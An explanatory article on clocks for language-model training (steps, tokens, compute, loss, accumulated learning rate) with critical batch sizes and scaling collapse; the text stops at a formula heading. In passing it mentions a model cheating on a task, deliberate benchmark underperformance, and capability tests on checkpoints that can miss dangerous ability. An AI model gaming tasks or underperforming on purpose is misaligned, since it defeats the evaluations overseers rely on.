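# How to measure a model's progress through training: steps, tokens, compute, loss and internal measures

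## What can serve as a clock, and how the readings convert

Training a large language model takes weeks or months, and researchers often want to know when during training something happened, such as when the model began to do well on an exam or first cheated on a task. A training clock is any quantity they can use to date such an event. It can be the number of updates to the model, the amount of text the model has processed, the amount of computation done, or the number of days that have passed. It can also be how well the model predicts text, or something researchers measure inside the model.

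Two models of different sizes can be at the same point on one clock and far apart on another, so "the behaviour appeared halfway through training" means little unless the writer names the clock. The choice of clock also matters outside research. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to a model once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry set shared limits based on prediction error.

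### The parts of a training run

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and fixed rules for using them to predict what comes next in a text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the start of training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. Training then updates the parameters in steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's prediction at every position with the actual next token, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and shifts all of them slightly.

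The learning rate sets the size of the shift. It usually changes over the run according to a learning-rate schedule, and in many runs it climbs quickly at the start and then falls slowly. Some theorists use the sum of all the learning rates so far as a clock. Every so often the program saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, which researchers can test later.

The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token when predicting it. The loss is the average of this error over many tokens, in units called nats. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. A loss of 2.96 means that the model typically gave the right token about one chance in 19. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread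 its guesses evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8.

### Steps, tokens, compute and hours

Steps are the easiest thing to count. To get from steps to tokens, multiply by the batch size:

tokens = steps × tokens per batch

*Pythia* (2023) describes a family of open models built for studying training. Every model in the family, whatever its size, trained on batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens per step, and the team saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A given step therefore corresponds to the same number of tokens for every model in the family, but the conversion differs between families. The standard batch of Kaplan and colleagues was 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, a quarter as large, so step 1,000 means 2.1 billion tokens in *Pythia* and half a billion in their work. If the batch grows during a run, as it often does, multiplying steps by batch size no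 longer gives the token count, and one has to add up the batches.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate comes from Kaplan and colleagues:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six counts operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once per token and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or four more. The estimate leaves out attention, the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the passage, which grows with the passage's length. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their models' width, the number of values the network carries for each token, was large compared with one twelfth of the passage length. For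 a model 4,096 wide reading passages of 16,384 tokens, the neglected work would be a third of the rest if attention covered the whole passage in every layer. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, repeats the condition but puts the number of parameters where the width should be, so practically any language model would meet it.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. With that adjustment, the rule is a good approximation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

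Wall-clock time converts to compute by way of the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

The last factor varies the most, and Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. It can also change within a run for reasons unrelated to learning. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the ZGCM Team at the Zhongguancun Academy describes training an open 7.39-billion-parameter model. Training speed fell from 585 to 554 trillion operations per second per chip after the team restarted a job, and recovered when they cleared the chips' memory at intervals. At the lower speed, a day of training covered 5% fewer tokens. Hours are therefore a poor clock for dating what a model can do, though they are useful for tracking electricity costs.

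Training software tracks many of these counts at once. MosaicML's *time*, a module in its training library, records batches, samples, tokens, wall-clock time and epochs (full passes through the data), and lets users schedule an event at a fraction of the run, such as 50%. A fraction is the least useful of these measures for comparing runs, because it depends on the run's planned length.

Researchers can also use quantities from inside the network as a clock, such as how large the weights have grown or how strongly one component has specialized in a particular function. No general formula converts these measures into tokens or compute, so they have to be computed at each checkpoint.

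### From compute to loss

Loss has no exact conversion either, but it has a well-known approximate one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their final losses. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the team then built on its results. With N for parameters and D for tokens, and the published constants, it reads:

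L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term, E in the general form, is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second is the added loss from having finitely many parameters, and the third is the added loss from finite training.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 3 billion tokens, the second term is 0.354 and the third is 0.912, so the loss is 2.96. The run has used 6 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the second term shrinks to 0.162, so the third can be as large as 1.104 for the same loss, which takes only 1.5 billion tokens. Each token requires ten times as much compute, however, so the run uses 9.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If a skill appears whenever the loss falls to 2.96, the larger model acquires it earlier than the smaller one when progress is measured in tokens (half as many)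 but later when it is measured in compute (five times as much).

The size of the gap depends on how long the small model trains, and so does its direction on the compute clock:

| Tokens, 1-billion model | Loss of both models | Tokens, 10-billion model | Compute, 1-billion model | Compute, 10-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2.96 | 1.5 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 billion | 2.39 | 20 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
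| 1 trillion | 2.22 | 74 billion | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 4.4 × 10²¹ |

By a trillion tokens, the small model gains so little from more text that the large one reaches the same loss with less compute as well as fewer tokens. According to the formula, a 1-billion-parameter model never gets below a loss of 2.04, however long it trains, so the two models can't be compared at lower losses.

Steps can come out either way. With Pythia's batch size, the two runs in the first row last about 1,430 and 720 steps. Give the larger model a batch a quarter as big and it needs about 2,890, so the event now comes later by steps and still earlier by tokens. (That assumes that a token does the same good in a small batch as in a large one, which holds only up to what researchers call the critical batch size.)

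The formula has known faults. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published plot and found that the constants fitted them badly. One cause was rounding: the last exponent should have been 0.2849, and writing 0.28 inflates the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was a fitting program that stopped too early. Their own fit is

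L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The result in the first row of the table holds after the change. The shared loss becomes 2.89, and the larger model still needs about 1.5 billion tokens and uses 5.1 times the compute.

A more serious concern about that row is that it has only 1.5 billion tokens for 10 billion parameters. That is 0.15 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% above those of other runs with similar compute. A real 10-billion-parameter model would probably need more than 1.5 billion tokens. The middle row is more reliable and supports the same conclusion, though the refit lowers the larger model's extra compute there from 2 times to 1.5.

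The formula also describes only finished runs. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model partway through a long learning-rate schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so a checkpoint at 3 billion tokens of a 130-billion-token run would have a higher loss than the formula predicts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the key results hold under all three possible interpretations of the original parameter counts. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula fits the original data well but predicts worse the further one extrapolates in compute. The formula is good enough to illustrate how the clocks diverge, but not to date an event in a particular run.

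### A real run on the token clock

*ZGCM-1* provides an unusually full record of one model's progress. The team tested 54 checkpoints, from 0.04 to 4.19 trillion tokens, on the same questions and with no further training before the test. They calculated each checkpoint's position in training from the number of passages consumed, so it stayed exact while the batch size grew. At full size, a batch held about 12.6 million tokens. The learning rate was constant, so a decaying schedule can't explain the late scores.

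The scores below are percentages, each averaged over five neighbouring checkpoints. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and GSM-Symbolic contains reworked versions of such problems. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

| Test | Start | Near 1.0 trillion | Near 2.5 trillion | End | Share of total gain by 2.5 trillion |
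|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92% |
| GSM8K | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 96% |
| WinoGrande | 50.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 84% |
| HumanEval | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 76% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 76% |

At 60% of the tokens, the model had made 92% of its progress on MMLU and about three quarters of its progress in programming. Someone who tracked only MMLU would have thought the run was nearly over at 2.5 trillion tokens. The last figure in the table is uncertain because GSM-Symbolic had only 50 questions, so each one moves the score by two points, but a rise of nearly 15 points is hard to attribute to that alone.

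A token count also doesn't reflect changes in the training text. After the first trillion tokens, the team raised the share of code and mathematics. After the main stage ended at 4.19 trillion tokens, the team trained the model on another 600 billion that contained more worked reasoning and instructions. It used a different test for this stage, briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint before measuring MMLU, and the score rose from 44.2 to 72.6. The final checkpoint had three passes of fine-tuning and the earlier ones had two, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a gain of 28 points over 0.6 trillion tokens is much larger than the 2.6 points gained over the last 1.7 trillion tokens of the main stage.

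### Four tests for a clock

How well a clock suits a purpose depends on whether models with the same reading behave the same way, whether readings are comparable across runs, whether anyone can know the reading in advance, and whether the clock is hard to manipulate.

Two copies of the same model can behave differently after training on the same number of tokens with the same compute. The ZGCM Team trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on 10 billion tokens with the same mixture of sources, once in random order and once with the plainer general prose first. The second version predicted mathematics slightly better (0.94 bits per byte of text against 0.97) and MMLU material worse (1.12 against 1.03). Loss has an advantage over tokens and compute because it measures what the model does, but it is an average, so models with different skills can have the same loss. In the synthetic task in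 *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), the loss on each answer stays flat for a while and then drops. These drops come at different times and add up to a smooth overall curve. Loss can also rise during training. In *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics* (2026), a small model's loss on held-out text (text kept out of training) fell to 2.80 after 4 million tokens, then rose by 6 million to 2.89, a value it had already passed on the way down.

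Raw step counts aren't comparable between runs with different batch sizes. Loss is also hard to compare, because it depends on the test text and on how that text is split into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants in their loss formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenization. Bits per byte corrects for differences in tokenization by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, but it still depends on the test text. Compute has the same unit everywhere, but the same amount can produce different amounts of learning. The ZGCM Team estimate that their recipe reaches a given loss 4.2 times faster than a standard one. By their breakdown, a factor of about 2.1 comes from faster processing and the remaining factor of 2 from needing fewer steps and less data. Forecasters try to account for better methods with effective compute, the amount of compute an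 older reference method would need for the same result.

A developer can calculate steps, tokens and compute before the run begins, which matters to regulators. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify beforehand. The European Commission accepts estimates made before training ends if they are accurate to within 30%. Loss can only be forecast in advance, and internal measures can hardly be predicted at all.

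Manipulation matters when something depends on the reading, such as a legal duty or a promise to stop. Erben and colleagues favour compute partly because outsiders such as cloud providers could check the chip-hours without seeing the model. They warn that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on benchmarks. Compute also has weaknesses, which lie in the rules for what to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, but one who trains a small model on the outputs of a large one need not count the compute used to train the large one.

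## Changing the batch size or the learning rate

Steps and tokens give conflicting measures of progress when a developer changes the batch size, because a model trained on larger batches usually needs fewer steps but more tokens to reach a given loss. The learning rate causes a related problem, because a step at a lower learning rate changes the model's weights less. Developers vary both settings between runs and often within them.

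### Trading steps for data

Each step moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The training program can't compute the gradient over all possible text, so it estimates the gradient from the batch. When the batch is very small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each step much more useful. Once the batch is so large that the estimate is close to exact, doubling the batch mostly wastes the extra text.

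McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put numbers on this. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size B. If the loss is roughly quadratic nearby, and the learning rate is the best one for that batch size, then one step achieves

reduction in loss = largest possible reduction / (1 + B_noise / B)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the gradients of single examples vary compared with the gradient they have in common. To make as much progress as one noiseless step, the program therefore needs 1 + B_noise/B ordinary steps, which use B + B_noise examples. Adding these up over a run that would take S_min noiseless steps gives

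steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

E_min is the smallest number of training examples (tokens, for a language model) that can reach the same loss. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min / S_min, which equals the average noise scale over the run.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| B_crit / 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
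| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 | 5 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of steps falls to a quarter and the number of tokens quadruples. If a skill appears whenever the loss reaches a certain value, it appears in the large-batch run after a quarter as many steps and four times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so it also quadruples.

McCandlish and colleagues found this shape in most of their experiments, which ranged from classifying handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. Runs with batches far below the critical size behaved alike at equal numbers of examples, and runs with batches far above it behaved alike at equal numbers of steps. Tokens are therefore the better measure of progress for comparing small-batch runs, and steps for comparing very large-batch ones.

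### The critical batch size grows

A run can start on one side of the critical batch size and end on the other. For a small language model in the 2018 experiments, the critical batch size was about 700 tokens at the start of training and about 100,000 for the run as a whole.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size more directly in OLMo, a family of open language models. The team trained copies of checkpoints from different points in training on 2 billion more tokens, each with a different batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the smaller ones. It was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, in both the 1-billion- and the 7-billion-parameter model. The team then trained a 1-billion-parameter model, doubling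 the batch size twice as the critical batch size rose. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps. Comparing those two runs by step number would therefore mean comparing very different stages of training.

The same measurements are evidence against using the noise scale as a shortcut for estimating the critical batch size. In OLMo, the noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size. The derivation of the noise scale assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step subtracts the learning rate times the estimated gradient. Language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which also rescale the update to each parameter.

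Larger models usually train on more text, so it was unclear whether model size or the amount of data raises the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, varied the two separately in models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. According to their fits, the critical batch size is only about 26% higher for the largest model than for the smallest if both train on the same 3 billion tokens, but about 3.5 times as high if the data grows in proportion to the model. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, also found that it depends mainly on the amount of data, using a different architecture, dataset and learning-rate schedule. The critical batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.46 in their fit and 0.47 in Zhang's, so four times the data roughly doubles it.

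Kaplan and colleagues predicted the critical batch size from the loss. Bergsma and colleagues found that this works only among models of the same size, or among models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. Knowing a run's loss therefore isn't enough to work out how many steps a larger batch would have saved.

Papers define the critical batch size differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. In the 2018 paper, it is the batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum data. Zhang and colleagues allow only 20% extra data, which by the 2018 formula happens at a fifth of that batch size. The critical batch size can also depend on the measure used. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports that, for models trained on records of user activity, it was about 570 for loss but only about a third of that for ranking measures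 that give most weight to the top results. If language models behave similarly, a larger batch could delay reaching a given benchmark score by more tokens than it delays reaching a given loss.

### Where the 2018 formula fails

With AdamW, a larger batch can need less data than a smaller one, although the formula, taken literally, implies that a batch of one example needs the least. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on about 12 billion tokens at eight batch sizes, retuning the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights) for each. The loss was 2.579 with 63 sequences per batch, 2.563 with 252, 2.592 with 1,008 and 2.891 with 8,064. All eight runs used the same number of tokens and the same amount of compute.

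In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) replaces the Chinchilla formula's term for data with one term for the batch size and another for the number of steps. On a large public set of runs, his formula puts the best batch size at 0.667 × tokens^0.566, which is about 1.1 million tokens for a run of 100 billion and 4.1 million for a run of a trillion. Missing the best size by a factor of two matters little, because the range that wastes no more than 5% of compute spans roughly a factor of four. The same fit puts the unavoidable loss at about zero, which can't be right for text, so its batch sizes are more trustworthy than its losses. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that batch size mattered even less for a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens. With the learning rate retuned each time, the best loss varied by at most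 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by 0.004 up to 2 million. Token count is therefore a good measure of progress across ordinary batch sizes, provided that developers retune the other settings.

If they don't, even the order of the runs can change. For *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters at one constant learning rate, with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Early on, small batches reached a given loss with less text, as the 2018 formula predicts. Later the curves crossed, and large batches needed less text. The team concluded that the critical batch size no longer applies in this setting. But the 2018 derivation assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, and these runs all used the same one. The crossing may come from noise that persists when small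 batches are used with a high learning rate.

### Adding up the learning rates

The accumulated learning rate is meant to measure progress in a way that doesn't depend on how a developer divides training into steps. If there is no noise and each step is very small, the parameters follow a smooth downhill path called gradient flow, and a step with learning rate η moves them along it by time η. Their progress along the path therefore depends on the sum of the learning rates, not on the number of steps.

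If a model has one parameter and its loss is half the square of that parameter's distance from its best value, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance by 1 − η. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, 36.77% of the distance remains. After 500 steps at 0.002, 36.75% remains. The second run takes half as many steps, but both have an accumulated learning rate of 1 and end almost the same distance from the best value.

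Real training has noise, and a high learning rate amplifies it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a law that includes both effects and covers the whole loss curve instead of only the final loss. A follow-up, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, gives the simplest form, for a batch size of one. Write t for the accumulated learning rate and η_j for the learning rate at step j:

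excess loss after step k ≈ S(t_k) + sum over earlier steps j of K(t_k − t_j) × η_j²

Excess loss is the loss above the unavoidable error. S is the signal-learning term, the error that would remain if there were no noise, and depends only on the accumulated learning rate. S falls roughly as t^−s, where a smaller s means a harder task. The sum is the noise-forgetting term. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and K measures how much of that noise remains after further training. K falls roughly as t^−(2 − 1/q), where q describes how quickly the model's features decline in importance. Dividing each step's noise by its batch size accounts for larger batches.

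The curves cross because, at a constant learning rate, the signal term keeps shrinking while the noise term settles at a level proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. This level is higher for a small-batch run, so a large-batch run eventually reaches a lower loss after training on the same amount of text.

The theorem covers a much simpler model than a language model. It learns only the weights on fixed features, and it trains by plain SGD, seeing each example once. The theorem also assumes that the importance of the features and their contribution to the right answer both follow power laws, that the labels carry constant random noise, and that the features don't produce extreme values too often. Even under these assumptions, the law holds only up to constant factors. The 2025 paper fits a curve of the same form to language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, which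 is useful but doesn't prove that the law applies to them.

### Runs with the same accumulated learning rate

Accumulated learning rate is not enough on its own to predict a run's loss. In *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter language model for 196,608 steps at a constant learning rate, then copied it into eleven runs. The learning rate stayed constant in one run and decayed at different speeds in the others. The batch size was the same throughout, and all eleven runs stopped at the same accumulated learning rate. The faster the learning rate had decayed, the lower the loss, although the gains became small among the fastest schedules.

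That rules out accumulated learning rate alone as a measure of progress in this setting. The result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the runs differed greatly in length. By the formula for the schedules, the constant run needed another 14,336 steps to reach the stopping point, while the fastest-decaying run needed about 1.15 million and so read 80 times as much additional text. In the theory, the extra text and the reduced noise are one effect, because batch size divided by learning rate both controls the noise and equals the number of examples read per unit of accumulated learning rate. The experiment used a single random seed.

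A second experiment matched the path of that ratio too. Wang and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 6.5 billion tokens and compared two ways of reducing the noise over the last 1.3 billion. One run kept the batch at 16 passages and lowered the learning rate, while the other kept the learning rate and raised the batch to as many as 160 passages, at which point one of its steps corresponded to ten of the first run's. The loss curves were far apart when plotted against steps but nearly coincided when plotted against accumulated learning rate. However, the two runs had also read the same text at each matched point, so plotting against tokens would have lined them up as well. The experiment is therefore evidence against steps as a measure of progress, but it doesn't favour accumulated learning rate over tokens.

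Better evidence for the theory is that a fit to one schedule predicted the loss under another. The team fitted a seven-parameter version of the law to a run whose learning rate fell in two stages, and the same fit predicted the loss curve of a run with a different decay. On three datasets, the fitted exponent for forgetting noise was between 0.95 and 1.02. The original theorem requires an exponent above 1, so language models seem to be at the very edge of the range it covers, where old noise fades most slowly.

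The unit also depends on the optimizer. For Muon, the curves lined up when the team summed the squares of the learning rates instead of the learning rates themselves. They chose that rule using a short calibration rather than deriving it from the theory.

So no single count of optimization progress determines the loss, even in these small models. The loss also depends on the recent history of the learning rate and batch size, because that history determines how much noise remains in the weights.

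### Checkpoints taken before the learning rate falls

Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls towards zero at the end. The high learning rate in the constant phase adds noise to the weights. A checkpoint from this phase therefore has a higher loss than the same model would have after a short decay, even though the model learns very little during the decay.

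The functional scaling law can show how large the effect might be. The table below uses s = 0.3, q = 2, a batch size of one and a learning rate of 0.1, with the law's unknown constants set to 1. During the decay, the learning rate falls linearly to zero.

| Steps at full learning rate | Steps of decay | Error still to be learned | Error from noise | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
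| 1,100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 373 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Another 100 steps at the full learning rate lower the excess loss from 0.43 to 0.42, but 100 steps of decay lower it to 0.37, almost entirely by removing noise. The last row is a problem for anyone who measures progress by loss. A run whose learning rate decays early has the same loss after 473 steps as the undecayed run has after 1,000, yet the undecayed run has learned more, and a short decay would lower its loss further. These figures are for an idealized regression problem, and the gap in a real model could be larger or smaller.

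In theory, the gap between runs with and without a final learning-rate decay widens as runs get longer. On hard tasks, Li and colleagues find that the best achievable excess loss after N examples falls as N^(−s) with the decay, but only as N^(−s/(1+s)) at a constant learning rate. For s = 0.3, ten times the data divides the excess loss by 2.0 with the decay and by 1.7 without it.

Keeping the learning rate low throughout would avoid the problem but slow learning. Li and colleagues prove that, for hard tasks in their setting, the best schedule stays at the highest stable learning rate for most of the run and decays only near the end. The decay takes up a smaller share of longer runs.

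For testing, the remedy is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy with a decaying learning rate, and test that copy while the main run continues. Each test then takes extra compute. Averaging the weights over many recent steps takes less compute and cancels much of the noise. Zhang and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate and evaluated a running average of the weights. This reached a target loss about as efficiently as schedules with a decay, especially with large batches, and consistently did better than a constant learning rate without averaging.

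This matters when a company tests a model at fixed points in training for dangerous levels of ability, because a checkpoint may fall short of a level that a copy would pass after a short learning-rate decay. The *ZGCM-1* scores also come from checkpoints at a constant learning rate, so they probably understate what the model could have done at each point after such a decay.

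## Loss curves of different-sized models that fall on one line

Developers can also date events by the fraction of the planned run that a model has completed. This fraction is a poor way to compare unrelated runs, but it is more useful for models of different sizes that share a training recipe. When two such models are both halfway through, they are at the same point in the learning-rate schedule. In 2025 researchers found that the loss curves of such models also nearly coincide after a simple rescaling, an effect they call scaling collapse.

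### How the rescaling works

The first step is to divide time by the length of the run, so that every run goes from 0 to 1. The second is to subtract the floor, or unavoidable loss, which leaves the excess loss. The third is to divide the excess loss by its value at the end of the same run, so that every curve ends at 1:

rescaled loss at fraction x = (loss at x − floor) / (final loss − floor)

A rounded version of the Chinchilla formula shows why this can work. Set both exponents to 0.35 and choose the constants so that 20 tokens per parameter is the best use of compute:

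L = 1.8 + 482 / N^0.35 + 1375 / D^0.35

Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion, both at a constant learning rate, and that the formula also holds partway through a run.

| Fraction of run | Loss, 1-billion model | Loss, 10-billion model | Rescaled loss, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.91 | 2.29 | 1.62 |
| 25% | 2.70 | 2.20 | 1.31 |
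| 50% | 2.58 | 2.15 | 1.14 |
| 100% | 2.48 | 2.10 | 1 |

At each fraction of training, the two models have different losses, but their excess loss is the same multiple of its final value. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data divide both error terms by 10^0.35, or about 2.2, so the larger model's excess loss is lower by that factor throughout training. Dividing each model's excess loss by its final excess loss cancels the factor.

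### Evidence from small models

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu, Xiao and colleagues tested this on transformers, the type of network behind language models, with about 10 to 80 million parameters. Some learned to predict small greyscale images pixel by pixel, and others to predict chess games in written notation. The team also trained simpler networks on an artificial regression task. For each task, they estimated how many tokens make the best use of compute at each model size, then trained each model on that many tokens.

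To judge how closely the curves matched, they compared the spread of the rescaled curves with the noise in a single model's excess loss, which is how much that loss varies when only the random seed changes. At a constant learning rate, the spread and the noise were about equal. When the learning rate fell to zero, the spread was smaller than the noise for up to the last half of the run.

Part of that tightness comes from the rescaling itself. Dividing each run's loss by its own final loss forces all the curves to meet at the end and cancels any random variation that persists from the middle of the run to the end. Qiu and colleagues point out that dividing by the average final loss instead would raise the spread back to the level of the seed noise. A falling learning rate helps this cancellation because a run then picks up little new noise between a late checkpoint and the end.

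The match is still informative because small changes to the training setup can break it. In the chess experiment, the best number of tokens grew as the number of parameters to the power 1.02. The team raised the exponent to 1.2, which gives the largest models roughly 45% more data relative to the smallest. Final losses got only slightly worse, but the curves separated visibly. In the regression task, using one learning rate for all widths separated the curves even among small models whose final losses were practically identical.

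The two exponents in the loss formula don't have to be equal for the curves to coincide. Suppose that the excess loss is t^−μ + p^−ν, for t tokens and p parameters in suitable units. At the best split of a compute budget, moving a little compute from tokens to parameters gains nothing, which requires μ × t^−μ = ν × p^−ν. The ratio of the two error terms is then r = ν/μ at every size, and the rescaled loss is

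(r × x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1)

The curve no longer depends on model size. This also holds if every model trains for twice its best length, or any other fixed multiple, though the shared curve then has a different shape.

This derivation covers only a constant learning rate. For other schedules, Qiu and colleagues add a noise term proportional to the current learning rate times the variance of the gradient, and compare runs at equal accumulated learning rate. They found that the ratio of gradient variance to excess loss depended on the fraction of the run completed and hardly at all on model size. A schedule therefore changes every model's curve by about the same factor at each point, so the curves still coincide. One fitted constant was enough to predict the image models' losses across schedules, sizes and run lengths. Their theoretical model is rough, though. It omits a smaller term that the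 full theory includes, and adding that term back sometimes made the predictions worse in the regression task.

*Abra* (2026) reports a similar result for six diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In the first 15% of training, their rescaled loss curves came to differ by no more than the variation between random seeds.

### What has to match in language models

Qiu and colleagues used small models and no weight decay, so it was unclear whether ordinary language models would behave the same way. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 600 loss curves from models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, then trained a family of models called Celerity with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves for different sizes coincided when the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate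 schedule and the same AdamW timescale.

The AdamW timescale measures how long the weights retain the effect of an update, as a fraction of the training run. Weight decay makes old updates fade, so the weights amount to a running average of past updates over roughly 1 / (learning rate × weight decay) steps. Dividing that number by the total number of steps gives the timescale. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the average covers about 10,000 steps, so the timescale for a run of 100,000 steps is about 0.1. In a 610-million-parameter model, changes to the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had nearly the same effect on the loss curve's shape when they changed the timescale by the same amount.

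Tokens per parameter matter because a model that trains for longer makes a larger share of its progress early in its run. Under the rounded formula above, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has 1.62 times its final excess loss when it is 10% of the way through training. For a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, the ratio is only 1.38.

That is one reason the curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't coincide. Meta trained all of them on about 2 trillion tokens, so the 7-billion-parameter model had 286 tokens per parameter and the 70-billion-parameter model had 29. The AdamW timescale also differed between them.

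The Celerity models were trained at 20, 80 or 234 tokens per parameter. Their loss curves matched closely at 80. At 20, the curves differed slightly early on, which Bergsma and colleagues attributed to the learning rate's initial rise taking up a different share of each run. At 234, the larger models departed from the shared curve late in training because their loss on the training text fell further than expected, while their loss on held-out text fell as expected.

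Bergsma and colleagues found that the curves lined up best when they divided by the final loss without subtracting a floor, which doesn't fit the theory. Under the rounded formula, curves divided this way shouldn't line up, because at the 10% mark the two models would be at 1.17 and 1.09 times their final losses. The team leaves the reason for future work.

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, a paper from Meta, give a recipe for keeping the curves together:

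- Keep the number of tokens per parameter, the optimizer and the shape of the learning-rate schedule the same at every size.
- Make the peak learning rate and the weight decay inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. A run four times as long uses half of each, which keeps the AdamW timescale constant.
- Use models that are large enough, such as at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 1 billion at 100.

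They also recommend keeping the ratio of width to depth constant and, for mixture-of-experts models, using the same number of experts. The square-root rule is not essential, since other ways of holding the timescale constant also work.

Bu and colleagues found that a family of models can be consistently mistuned and still share a loss curve, so the coincidence is weaker evidence of well-tuned training than both 2025 papers suggest. They trained a family with learning rates and weight decays from a quarter to two and a half times the best setting. The curves coincided in every case, though most tightly at the best setting.

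### A formula for the shared curve

Bu and colleagues also propose a formula for the curve. Write s(x) for the learning rate at fraction x, divided by its peak, and S(x) for the area under s up to that point, which is the accumulated learning rate in relative units. The shared curve is then

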